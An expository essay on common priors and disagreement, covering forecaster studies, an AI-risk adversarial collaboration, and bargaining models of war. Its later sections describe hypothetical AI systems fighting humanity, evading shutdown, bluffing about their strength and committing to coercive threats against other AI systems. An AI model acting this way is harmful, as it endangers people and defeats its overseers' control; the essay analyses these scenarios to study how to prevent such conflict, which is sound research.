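Under a common prior, avg(x; S) is the probability that the event happens and x is in S, because x is a conditional probability. Likewise, avg(y; T) is the probability that the event happens and y is in T. Their difference therefore can't exceed the probability that x is in S and y is not in T, and swapping the forecasters gives the other half of the condition. The condition is also sufficient for a common prior, though this is harder to prove. If S and T contain every possible value, both outer terms are zero and the condition reduces to the equal-averages test.

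*Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) showed that the condition is a quantitative version of Aumann's theorem. If x is in S exactly when y is in T, the outer terms are zero and the two forecasters' average estimates over those cases must be equal. If the two events nearly always coincide, the averages must be nearly equal.

Suppose two forecasters each say r half the time and 1 − r half the time, with r above 1/2. Setting S = {r} and T = {1 − r} in the condition shows that, if they have a common prior, they must give the same number in at least a fraction 2r − 1 of cases. Forecasters who say 0.8 or 0.2 must therefore agree at least 60% of the time. Those who say 2/3 or 1/3 need to agree only a third of the time, so they can have a common prior and still contradict each other in most cases.

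Arieli and colleagues also interpret the condition in terms of trade. Take two forecasters who say 0.8 or 0.2, each half the time, and agree only half the time. Whenever the first says 0.8, a dealer sells him a ticket for 0.8 that pays 1 if the event happens. Whenever the second says 0.2, the dealer buys such a ticket from her for 0.2. On average, the dealer receives 0.4 and spends 0.1 per case, which leaves 0.3 before any payouts. In the quarter of cases where both say 0.8, the dealer sells a ticket without buying one, which costs at most 1 each time, or 0.25 per case on average. The dealer therefore makes at least 0.05 per case on average. But both forecasters trade at what they think the ticket is worth, so with a correct common prior they would break even on average, and so would the dealer. The argument resembles the no-bet theorem, except that the dealer needs to know only how often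 each pair of estimates occurs.

With three or more forecasters, checking each pair for a common prior isn't enough. Arieli and colleagues give the example of three forecasters whose estimates are independent of one another and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any two of them could share a prior, but all three could not.

### How often forecasters can be nearly opposite

Private information alone can produce a very large gap between two estimates, though people often take such a gap as a sign of different priors. Suppose that of every eleven orders, nine arrive on time, one gets stuck at the factory and one gets stuck at the port. The buyer hears only about factory delays and her agent only about port delays. If either hears of a delay, their estimate of the probability that the order will arrive on time is 0. Otherwise it is 0.9, because nine of the ten remaining orders arrive on time. In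 two orders out of eleven, one party estimates 0 and the other 0.9, although they share a correct prior.

Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*, give a short proof that if δ is below 1/2, two forecasters with a common prior differ by 1 − δ or more with probability at most 2δ. When they are that far apart, one says at most δ and the other at least 1 − δ, so one of them has given the actual outcome a probability of at most δ. The event happens in at most a fraction δ of the cases where a forecaster says δ or less, and fails to happen in at most a fraction δ of those where a forecaster says 1 − δ or more. Each forecaster therefore makes such an error in at most a fraction δ of all cases, so the two can be that far apart in at most 2δ of them.

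Burdzy and Pal (2019) proved in *Contradictory predictions* that the exact limit is 2δ/(1 + δ). The factory and port example reaches it, since 0.2/1.1 = 2/11. Cichomski and Petrov (2022) found in *A combinatorial proof of the Burdzy–Pitman conjecture* that the limit is 2δ(1 − δ) when the forecasters' estimates are also statistically independent.

| Estimates differ by at least | Greatest possible share of cases | Greatest share if the estimates are independent |
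|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.2% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 33.3% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 46.2% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 57.1% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

The jump in the last row comes from pairing a forecaster who knows nothing and always says 0.5 with one who always knows the outcome, so their estimates always differ by 0.5. Gaps of 0.5 or less, such as the one between the buyer's 0.5 and her agent's 0.8, can therefore occur in every case without being evidence against a common prior, provided that they go in both directions and the averages match.

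Burdzy and Pitman also show that the average gap can't exceed 2p(1 − p) for an event with prior probability p. That limit is 0.5 for an even chance but only 0.18 if 90% of orders arrive on time, so a record of events that are very likely or very unlikely is more revealing. As with the averages, an observer who finds a violation of any of these limits has ruled out only a prior that is both shared and correct.

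### What forecasters expect others to say

A record can also include what each forecaster expects the others to say. In *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, Libgober (2023) calls these expectations hypothetical beliefs. He considers a large population in which each member receives one piece of evidence, of the same kind as the others' and independent of theirs given the truth.

Suppose everyone says either 1/4 or 3/4 and the common prior is 1/2. If the event is going to happen, a quarter of the population says 1/4, and if it isn't, three quarters do. Someone who says 1/4 should therefore expect the share of others who say the same to be

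1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 5/8

If both groups instead expect only 9/16 of the population to agree with them, no common prior fits, but different priors do. Suppose those who say 1/4 started at 5/14, those who say 3/4 started at 9/14, and everyone's evidence points the right way 5/8 of the time. The first group's odds are then 5:9 × 3:5 = 1:3, or a probability of 1/4. It expects 1/4 × 3/8 + 3/4 × 5/8 = 9/16 of the population to agree with it.

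Libgober proves that if each group may have its own prior, every coherent pattern of estimates and hypothetical beliefs fits some choice of priors and evidence. An observer can therefore use such data to reject a common prior, but never different priors.

The data also fit an explanation in which everyone's evidence was uninformative and the groups started at 1/4 and 3/4. Libgober suggests distinguishing the two explanations by asking forecasters what they would have said if their evidence had been different. A forecaster now at 1/4 should answer about 0.48 if the evidence was informative, because 5:9 × 5:3 = 25:27, and still 1/4 if it wasn't.

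### Revising after hearing another estimate

Revisions are a more direct test of whether a gap between estimates comes from information. Suppose A revises after hearing B's estimate, and we look only at the cases where B said 0.8. If A and B share a correct prior, the event happens in 80% of these cases. A now knows B's number as well as everything A knew before, so A's revised estimates across these cases must average 0.8.

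The gap therefore closes on average, though it may widen in a particular case. In the four-state example, after B says 1/3, A's estimate is 1/2, 1/2 or 0, depending on the state. These average 1/3, which matches B's estimate, but in state 3 A ends up further from B than before.

If two agents have different priors and exchange all their evidence, they still disagree, but the ratio between their odds doesn't change, as with the shared record of 30 deliveries. If the buyer starts each order at odds of 1:1 and her agent at 4:1, the agent's odds will end up four times hers on every order.

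A stubborn listener, who gives too little weight to other people's evidence, also leaves a gap between the estimates, but its direction varies. The listener's estimate ends up too low when their own evidence was discouraging and too high when it was encouraging. It therefore takes a series of conversations to distinguish stubbornness from a different prior.

Laboratory experiments can separate private information from different priors because the experimenter sets the prior. In a common design, participants know that one of two urns has been picked at random with equal probability. One urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the other holds one red and two blue. Each participant privately sees one ball from the chosen urn, replaces it and publicly guesses the urn. If the first two people guess red, and their guesses match the balls they saw, a third person who sees a blue ball should put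 the odds of the mostly red urn at 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2:1 and also guess red.

Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 experiments on this kind of learning in 2010. He found that the average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was misleading exceeded 2:1, although anything above 1:1 should have been enough. Different priors can't explain this, since the experimenters fixed the prior and participants favored whatever evidence they had drawn. The participants may have trusted their own evidence too much, or they may have thought the others guessed carelessly. Weizsäcker calculated the odds from how often people's evidence turned out to be misleading, so his figure already allows for the mistakes others made, but participants could have expected more mistakes than that.

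Outside the laboratory, a listener often doesn't know what the other person has seen. *Did You See What I Saw?* (Kwasnica, Velthuis and Williams 2019) addresses this problem. Suppose you have seen a red ball and put the probability of the red urn at 2/3, and someone else also says 2/3. If they saw a separate draw, you should move to 4/5. If they saw the same draw as you, you should stay at 2/3. If you thought the two cases equally likely before you heard them, you should move to 5/7. A small revision is therefore a sign of stubbornness only if the listener knows the other person's evidence is separate.

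The speaker must also report their estimates honestly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that whatever makes it hard for people to share their data can make it just as hard to establish what they honestly believe. Someone protecting their reputation may privately accept another person's argument but repeat their old estimate.

### Public news and analysts' forecasts

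When two agents interpret public news in the same way, the ratio of their odds stays the same, although the gap between their probabilities can grow. If they start at 1% and 10%, and the news is nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, they move to 8.3% and 50%. An observer who compares only their probabilities could wrongly conclude that they interpreted the news differently.

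Financial analysts forecast quantities such as a company's earnings per share. In the standard model, each analyst moves part of the way from their old forecast toward the figure they think the news implies. If two analysts agree on that figure, their forecasts can't move apart in opposite directions. Suppose that after an announcement, one analyst raises her forecast from $1.10 to $1.20 and another lowers his from $1.00 to $0.90. She must think the announcement implies more than $1.10, and he must think it implies less than $1.00.

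Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, argued that the relation between trading volume and share returns around public announcements was inconsistent with investors all interpreting the news in the same way. They then tested the standard model on brokerage analysts' earnings forecasts and found that the revisions also seemed inconsistent with identical interpretations. A later paper, *Differential Interpretation of Public Information*, developed a measure of interpretation that sets aside differences in analysts' priors about earnings. It too found significant differences in how analysts interpret public news.

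These differences in interpretation could come from different priors about what announcements mean, as with the buyer and her agent, who disagreed about the accuracy of reviews. They could also come from private information. If a company reports rising inventories, an analyst who knows that a large customer is about to place an order will see them as preparation, while one who doesn't will see them as unsold goods. Both could be reasoning correctly from a common prior. Analysts may also exaggerate a revision to stand out, or hold one back to seem consistent, for the sake of their careers. The evidence makes it hard to maintain that everyone interprets public news the same way, but it doesn't show why interpretations differ.

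### Economic forecasters at long horizons

Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, separated information from priors by looking at how far ahead people were forecasting. They used monthly surveys by Consensus Economics from 1991 to 2008, in which an average of about 26 private-sector forecasters predicted US growth and inflation for the current and next calendar years. The surveys therefore included forecasts of the same year's figure made from 24 months to one month before that year ended.

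Their argument relies on growth and inflation tending to return to a long-run average. If 95% of any departure from that average carries over from each month to the next, 29% is left after 24 months. Forecasters who differ by one percentage point about current growth or inflation should then differ by less than a third of a point about its level two years later. Private information should therefore matter most at short horizons, and different beliefs about the long-run average at long ones.

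| Months ahead | Average spread of growth forecasts | Average spread of inflation forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.197 | 0.177 |
| 12 | 0.380 | 0.323 |
| 18 | 0.374 | 0.405 |
| 24 | 0.420 | 0.436 |

The spreads in the first rows are small partly because most of the year's growth has already happened by December. The figures from 12 to 24 months are more telling, because disagreement stays high or grows there even as current information becomes less useful.

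The forecasters also tended to keep their relative positions. Patton and Timmermann sorted them each year into the most optimistic, middle and most pessimistic thirds. If positions changed at random, a forecaster would have a 33% chance of staying in the same third the next year. For growth forecasts up to a year ahead, forecasters in the most optimistic third stayed there 63% of the time, and those in the most pessimistic third 45%. At longer horizons, the figures were all above 50%. This is hard to reconcile with the equal-averages test, because with a correct common prior, a better-informed forecaster's estimates would vary more but wouldn't be higher year after year.

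Patton and Timmermann concluded that differences in information could not explain the forecasters' disagreement, and attributed it to different priors or different models of the economy. They also found that forecasters disagreed more about growth during recessions, when forecasters seemed to rely more on their priors.

A wide spread of forecasts on one date would be much weaker evidence. *Forecast Dispersion and the Price Impact of Macroeconomic News* presents a model in which experienced and inexperienced analysts share a prior but disagree because their private signals differ in precision. Patton and Timmermann used the number of forecasts each forecaster had submitted as a rough measure of experience, and found almost the same spread among the more and less experienced.

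Reputation remains a possible explanation, because a bank known for its optimism may attract clients who like that, and would then have a reason to publish high forecasts whatever its economists believed. Eighteen years is also a short record for the equal-averages test, because it contains few recessions, and a forecaster who rightly worried about rare disasters would look too pessimistic in most years.

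### The disagreement about AI risk

The longest-range disagreement that researchers have studied in this way is about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks and found large differences between domain experts and generalist forecasters. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for a structured debate. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the debate. The participants who were concerned about AI were experts in the field, and the sceptics were mostly forecasters with excellent records on shorter-range questions.

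At the start, the median concerned participant put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported final medians of 20% and 0.12%. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Many participants said their revisions weren't due to the arguments they had heard.

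People who shared a prior and trusted one another's honesty and reasoning should have revised their estimates much more. The participants spent tens of hours on the project and could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case doesn't seem to explain why they didn't.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' conditional estimates implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates for 2100. So their disagreement doesn't come mainly from different expectations about the next few years.

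The groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. This question covered a wider range of harms, including large falls in population or wellbeing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights the sceptics' concern about this longer period. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon a catastrophe could happen and how bad it would be.

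Some of the remaining disagreement looks like a difference in priors. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had displaced others. The two groups had chosen different comparison classes before considering the details of AI. The concerned group was also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, so the groups disagreed about how much a given argument should count as evidence.

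But stubbornness and concern for reputation would have produced much the same result. Some participants may have been reluctant to abandon a position they or their group were known for, and nobody could score their forecasts for 2100 for decades. The organisers had also chosen people because they disagreed, so the results don't show how a typical expert would respond. A journal later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

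Participants in such projects often change their beliefs slowly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars recalled their own and their opponents' changes of mind from memory, which is weaker evidence than estimates recorded before and after a collaboration.

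The questions about 2030 allow a better test. The participants stated in advance how each answer would change their estimates, which committed them to a view of how strong that evidence would be. If someone learns an answer and nothing else relevant, but doesn't revise their estimate as they said they would, a difference in priors can't be the reason.

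## Bargaining and threats when estimates of strength or resolve differ

The participants in the AI risk debate could keep disagreeing with little harm to themselves, but when two parties are bargaining, a gap between their estimates can leave both worse off. Suppose the buyer claims damages for a late delivery, and she and the supplier each have an AI agent negotiate for them. If each agent estimates that its side would probably win in court, neither will give up much in a settlement, and the two sides may spend much of the disputed money on lawyers.

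Political scientists have studied this problem mainly to explain war. Wars destroy things that the two sides could have shared, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one.

### Fearon's model

Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the fighting destroys a share d of the prize and the winner takes the rest. If A wins with probability p, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, which adds up to 1 − d. An agreement can therefore give each side as much as it expects from fighting and leave d to share between them.

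Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* expresses the cost of war this way. Fearon's own version, which Slantchev and Tarar restate in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, uses a fixed cost for each side instead, but the reasoning is the same.

So far both sides agree on p. Now let A put its own chance of winning at a, and let B put its own chance at b. A won't accept less than a(1 − d), and B won't accept less than b(1 − d). No division satisfies both when

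(a + b)(1 − d) > 1

With d = 0.2, this gives:

| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | A's minimum | B's minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 1.04 |

In the second row the estimates conflict, but A and B can still agree on any share for A between 0.56 and 0.60. In the third row they can't agree on any share. In the last row a deal is impossible even though B expects to lose. A deal is impossible exactly when the two estimates add up to more than 1/(1 − d), which is 1.25 here. If fighting destroyed half the prize, they would have to add up to more than 2, which they can't, so a deal would always be possible.

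Political scientists call this situation mutual optimism, and Geoffrey Blainey made it one of the best-known explanations of war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, lists the explanations of war that Fearon found most plausible. The two sides may not trust each other to keep a deal, they may be unable to divide the prize, or they may have private information about their chances of winning and reasons to misrepresent it.

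Clifton takes from Robert Powell a method for settling disputes over a prize that can't be divided. If two countries trust the same war simulator, they can run it once, give the territory to the simulated winner and avoid a real war. But they have to agree that the simulator's odds are right. If it gives each country a 0.5 chance of winning and one of them still puts its own chance at 0.7, that country expects a payoff of 0.5 from the simulation and 0.56 from fighting, after allowing for the losses of war, so it would rather fight.

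### Readiness to fight as evidence

Whether such a gap lasts until the fighting starts depends on where it came from. Suppose it came from private information. Each side has new weapons that work with probability 1/2, and only that side knows whether its own work. A side wins with probability 0.8 if only its weapons work, 0.2 if only the other side's work, and 0.5 otherwise.

A side whose weapons work puts its chance of winning at ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65. If both sides' weapons work, the two estimates add up to 1.3. Fighting then appears to be worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to each side, while an equal split offers each only 0.5. Together the two sides expect 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 from fighting, which is more than the total of 1 they could divide, so there seems to be no deal both would accept.

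Now suppose they fight only if both turn down the equal split. A's refusal then makes a difference only if B refuses too, and B would refuse only if B's weapons work. In that case A's chance of winning is 0.5 and fighting is worth just 0.40. A should accept the split, and so should B.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, show with dice that this reasoning can take several steps. Alice and Bob each roll a die in private and then say whether they want to bet on having the higher roll. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee. If Alice considered only her own roll, she would bet with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob bets only with those rolls, Alice can't win with a 4, so she shouldn't bet with it. The same is true for Bob, and once both rule out 4s, neither can win with a 5. With a 6, they could only tie and lose the fee, so Alice and Bob never bet.

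Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot lead two sides with a common prior to fight. The proof assumes that fighting costs more than settling, that a war needs both sides to stand firm, and that both know when one is about to start. It averages over the states in which the two sides fight, as in the no-trade results described earlier. If both sides chose to fight in those states, fighting would have to be worth at least as much as a settlement to the two combined. But under a shared prior, their average chances of winning sum to 1, so fighting is worth only 1 − d to the pair, while a settlement is worth 1.

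The result can still hold when leaders ignore unwelcome news or fail to notice what the absence of a report implies. Fey and Ramsay prove this for leaders who never rule out the truth, as long as any two sets of states of the world that a leader might consider possible either don't overlap or one contains the other.

Different priors can still lead to fighting after both sides have shared what they know. Suppose A and B have inspected each other's weapons and know the same facts, but each starts from a prior that puts its own chance of winning at 0.65, the same estimate as in the weapons example. B learns nothing new from A's readiness to fight, because B already knew A's prior. Neither side has a reason to revise its estimate, so both stay at 0.65 and there is still no deal.

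Fey and Ramsay accept this. They also extend to games the earlier equivalence between starting from different priors and processing information badly. They prefer the term bad processing because it explains where the disagreement comes from.

### When either side can start the fight

Slantchev and Tarar think that Fey and Ramsay's theorem has little to do with information. In the theorem, either side can impose peace by choosing to negotiate, on terms that don't depend on what the other side will accept. Slantchev and Tarar give an example without uncertainty. Each side has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1 and would lose 1/4 in the fighting, so war is worth 1/4 to each. The settlement gives one side 4/5 and the other 1/5. The side that gets 1/5 would rather fight, but it has to take the settlement because its opponent chooses to negotiate. In a real crisis, nothing would stop it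 from attacking.

In one model, A makes a single offer, which B can accept or answer with war. Suppose B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only B knows which. B would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak. Fighting destroys 20% of the prize, so a strong B accepts nothing below 0.64 of the prize, while a weak B accepts 0.32.

If A offers 0.64, B always accepts and A keeps 0.36. If A offers 0.32, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.68. A strong B rejects the offer, and A gets 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from the war that follows. The average is 0.42, so A does better by making the low offer, and they fight half the time. The low offer remains A's best choice as long as A thinks the probability that B is strong is below 8/13, or about 0.62.

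A and B are both rational and share a prior throughout. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.4, and a strong B puts its chance at 0.8. Because a fight leaves only 0.8 of the prize, the shares they expect from fighting add up to 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of it. That is less than the whole prize, so a deal could have left both better off by their own estimates. A passed it up for the chance of a better one. Conflicting estimates can therefore cause a fight even when they are close enough to allow a deal.

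Fey and Ramsay replied that mutual optimism doesn't cause the war in models of this kind. Once B refuses, A knows that B is strong, so A is no longer optimistic. A would then gladly offer 0.64 and avoid the war, but the rules of the game don't allow a second offer.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that if B could be weak, moderately strong or very strong, A may still be optimistic after B refuses the lowest offer, because two of those possibilities remain. They also show that if A can always reopen talks after a refusal, B can never fight without A's consent. A then has no reason to concede anything, and in every equilibrium the existing division stays in place forever, a result they call "substantively silly".

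Readiness to fight is weaker evidence than readiness to bet. Someone with a good roll wants her opponent to think she has a bad one, while someone with a bad roll gains nothing by offering to bet, so an offer to bet is evidence of a good roll. In a crisis, both strong and weak sides want to seem strong. A show of readiness may therefore be a bluff, and is informative only if it carries a real risk of war.

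Fey and Ramsay's theorem is sound, but it fits bets better than most conflicts, because a bet needs both sides' consent. A supplier can't veto a lawsuit, and a country can't veto an attack on itself. So private information can lead to war even between sides that share a prior, because they may gamble on what the other is hiding or bluff about their own strength. They would have no need to do either if they could prove what they know. For example, if B could show A that it was strong, A would offer 0.64 immediately. Two sides with the same facts but different priors can't resolve their disagreement this way, because neither has anything left to reveal.

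### Smith and Stam's different priors

Alastair Smith and Allan Stam built a model on that kind of disagreement in a 2004 article, *Bargaining and the Nature of War*. In *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* (2006), they describe two nations with different priors about which would win if they fought to the end. They wanted to know how rational opponents who disagree in this way might settle their disagreement during a war.

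Battles can do this because both sides see who wins them. Here is a simple illustration with invented numbers. One side has the better army, which wins each battle with probability 2/3 and the whole war with probability 0.8. A and B each give a probability of 0.8 to having the better army themselves. Each victory for A doubles the odds, on both sides' reckoning, that A's army is better. If A keeps winning, and fighting on would always destroy a further 20% of the prize, their estimates change like this:

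| Battles A has won | A's estimate of its chance in the war | B's estimate of its chance | Sum × 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

A and B can make peace after the third battle, although they still disagree. Before and after every battle, A's odds that A has the better army are 16 times as high as B's odds that A does. Before the first battle, each side expected to win most of the battles and so convince the other, which made fighting more attractive to both.

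Smith and Stam had argued that countries with a common prior must draw the same conclusion from the same observation. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that Smith and Stam didn't need different priors. They give an example with six equally likely states, in which A would win a war in states 1 and 2. Each side can tell which group the state is in, but can't tell apart the states within a group. A's groups are {1}, {3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}, and B's are {1}, {2, 3, 5} and {4, 6}. In state 2, both put A's chance of winning at 1/3. Then both learn that the state is not 3. A's estimate stays at 1/3, but B is left with {2, 5} and moves to 1/2, so they now disagree even though they share a prior and have learned the same fact.

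The example refutes a claim about beliefs but doesn't explain why a war would happen. Fey and Ramsay's theorem implies that A and B wouldn't fight over this disagreement if war required both sides' consent. Smith and Stam wanted a difference in estimates that lasts even when each side knows the other's estimate and readiness to fight, which can't happen if the two sides share a common prior.

Fey and Ramsay's other objection is that different priors explain too little. They argue that saying nations fight because their priors differ is almost like saying nations fight because they like to. If the priors come from education, culture or experience, they differ because the nations have different information. If they don't, it is unclear what the priors represent. Smith and Stam replied that their approach is a useful way to study how opponents with divergent beliefs come to terms. Their model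 has some explanatory content, since the analyst must keep the same two priors through every battle. But it takes those priors as given, so analysts can't use it to identify which countries are likely to have different ones.

### War between humans and AI systems

Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a possible war between humanity and AI systems with human-level abilities and conflicting goals. He argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. He gives several kinds of reasons, which call for different remedies.

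An AI system's strength is hard to estimate. Benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory. The conflict might take place mostly on computer networks, where nobody has fought a war of this kind. Biological and chemical weapons might not affect AI systems. There is no record of wars between humans and AI systems. People also can't read a system's plans from its inner workings, its behaviour may change in new conditions, and it may decide far faster than they do.

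Goldstein acknowledges that difficulty in predicting the outcome does not make the two sides disagree, since both might estimate a probability of 0.5. This difficulty involves private information only where one side knows more than the other. A system might know its own plans better than its developers do, while the developers might have test results that the system has never seen. The absence of earlier wars also leaves the two sides without a shared record, so there is little to bring different priors together.

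Goldstein then gives reasons to expect actual disagreement. Humans and AI systems may have "very different epistemologies" and draw different predictions from the same data. The difference would lie in their priors about what the evidence means or in their rules for updating on it. Sharing more data may not help, because the two sides may interpret the new data differently too.

He also expects humans to be overconfident. People who think of AI systems as tools may never consider that one could be a serious opponent, and in effect put their own chance of victory at 1. If fighting destroys 20% of the prize, no deal is possible once the AI side puts its own chance above 0.25. The overconfidence could be a failure to think the matter through, which further thought might correct, or it could be a real prior of 1, which no evidence can change.

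His last reason, bluffing, involves private information. Each side may exaggerate its strength, and the other can't easily check because so little about AI capabilities is certain.

Goldstein's proposed measures fit this division. Closer monitoring of AI capabilities would reduce private information on the human side. Designing AI systems to analyse information in ways similar to humans would bring priors closer together. That would help prevent war even if the shared way of thinking were wrong, because a deal depends on the two sides agreeing about the odds. The two sides would also have to trust each other to keep the deal. If AI systems keep growing stronger, humans may doubt that a much stronger AI will respect today's agreement, and may decide to fight while they can still win.

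### A threat that nobody wanted to carry out

Two AI systems could also end up in conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that this could happen even if each system does what its developer wants. It compares the danger to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which neither government wanted a nuclear war but both came close to one. Part of the danger is what it calls the prior selection problem. Several priors may be reasonable and no rule of rationality picks out one, so separately built systems may end up with different ones.

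The article also suggests an answer to Fey and Ramsay's question about where different priors could come from. A system's priors could depend on the random weights it starts training with, or on which other agents it meets during training. Random starting weights are not information about the world, so two systems whose priors differ because of them have no evidence to exchange.

The article cites differences between cultures as evidence that training affects bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Average offers were usually 42% to 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. However, an offer depends on ideas of fairness as well as on what the proposer thinks the other player will accept, so these figures are weak evidence about priors.

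Clifton gives an example of how different priors could lead to disaster. One AI system, the threatener, demands resources from another, the target, and says it will do great damage if the target refuses. The target doesn't know whether the threatener has committed itself to doing this. The target would lose 30 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. If the target assigns probability x to the threatener being committed, it expects to lose 100x by refusing, so it should give in when x is above 0.3.

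A threatener that can commit itself will do so only if it expects the target to give in. It predicts the target's response using its own prior, which puts the probability of commitment at 0.4. The target would then lose 40 on average by refusing, so the threatener expects it to pay 30 instead and makes the commitment. But the target's prior is 0.2, so it expects to lose only 20 by refusing. It refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat.

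| Threatener's prior | Target's prior | What a threatener able to commit expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | The target will give in | The target pays 30 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | The target will refuse | No commitment |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | The target will refuse | No commitment |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | The target will give in | The target loses 100 |

The disaster happens only when the threatener's prior is above 0.3 and the target's is below 0.3. With any shared prior, the threatener predicts the target's choice correctly and never has to carry out the threat.

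The target is assumed to learn nothing from the threat itself, which is reasonable if bluffers make the same threats as committed systems. If bluffers made no threats, a threat would prove commitment, and the target would give in regardless of its prior.

The failure here comes from the threatener's assumption that the target shares its prior, more than from the difference in priors itself. A threatener that knew the target's prior was 0.2 would foresee the refusal and make no commitment. In Fearon's model, by contrast, two sides can know each other's priors exactly and still have no deal.

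Even some doubt in the threatener's mind about the target's prior could prevent the disaster. Suppose the threatener would gain 30 if the target gave in and would lose 50 by carrying out the threat. If it thinks the target will refuse with probability y, it expects to gain 30(1 − y) − 50y, which is positive only when y is below 0.375. However, the target can't create this doubt just by announcing a prior of 0.2, because every target would like threateners to think its prior is low.

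### An agreed rule for priors

Clifton proposes that the people who deploy the two systems agree beforehand on how both will estimate such a probability. They would choose a loss function, a formula that scores how badly a probability fits a set of observations. In a high-stakes encounter, both systems would then use the probability that best fits the data they have both seen.

Suppose the loss function is squared error, and both systems know of 20 similar threats that the targets refused. The threateners carried out 5 of them, so the best-fitting probability is 5/20 = 0.25. Both systems can work out that the target will refuse, so the threatener makes no commitment.

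A rule that uses only shared data gives neither side an estimate to misreport. Averaging the systems' own estimates would be simpler, but it would reward dishonesty. If the threatener reports 0.4 and the target claims to believe 0.1, the average is 0.25 and the target escapes the threat. The threatener could respond by reporting 0.7.

Clifton argues that systems could agree on a prior, even though one can't usually change one's beliefs without new evidence, because a system with limited computing power could reasonably have any of several priors, and its "beliefs" may be no more than a complicated property of a neural network. But the systems might not keep to the agreement. Suppose the rule gives 0.4 and the target still believes 0.2. The target refuses, because it would rather risk an expected loss of 20 than pay 30. If the threatener has trusted the rule and committed itself, the result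 is the same disaster as before. The rule therefore has to govern what the systems do, whatever they believe, and each developer needs some way to check that the other has built it in.

The rule also matters most when there are few data to fit, as would probably be true of unprecedented kinds of threats. Suppose both systems know of a single earlier case, in which the threatener backed down. The best-fitting probability of commitment is 0. If they instead start by assuming that every rate of commitment is equally likely, as in Aumann's coin example, they get (0 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 1/3. The target refuses and pays nothing under the first rule, but pays 30 under the second.

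The two sides will therefore want different rules and have to bargain over which to adopt. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down", and doubts that we can leave it to future AI systems to solve. It thinks today's developers are better placed to solve it, because they know too little to tell which rule would favour them and mainly want to avoid a catastrophe. That seems plausible for developers of similar strength, but a developer that already expects to have the most powerful system can guess that it will make threats more often than it receives them.

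The article also points out that developers probably can't set priors directly with current methods, because a trained network doesn't store them in any one place. Instead, developers could agree on training environments, rewards or a separate bargaining module. They could also build a single system together, which would remove the need for bargaining between systems.

One critic of Clifton's proposal used this last option as an objection, arguing that developers who can coordinate on their systems' priors could just as well deploy one system. In the critic's view, the underlying problem is that agents don't know whom they are dealing with, and different priors are only one form of it. Solutions that assume perfectly rational agents may therefore fail with real ones. The critic also expected things to go fairly well if even one of the two agents understands the other, which is true in the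 threat example when the threatener understands the target.

Another participant replied that there may be good reasons to have many systems, such as avoiding a single point of failure or a concentration of power. Developers might also be able to agree on priors for a few dangerous situations without coordinating on everything else. Where they can't, they would have to build agents that cope with partners whose priors they don't know.

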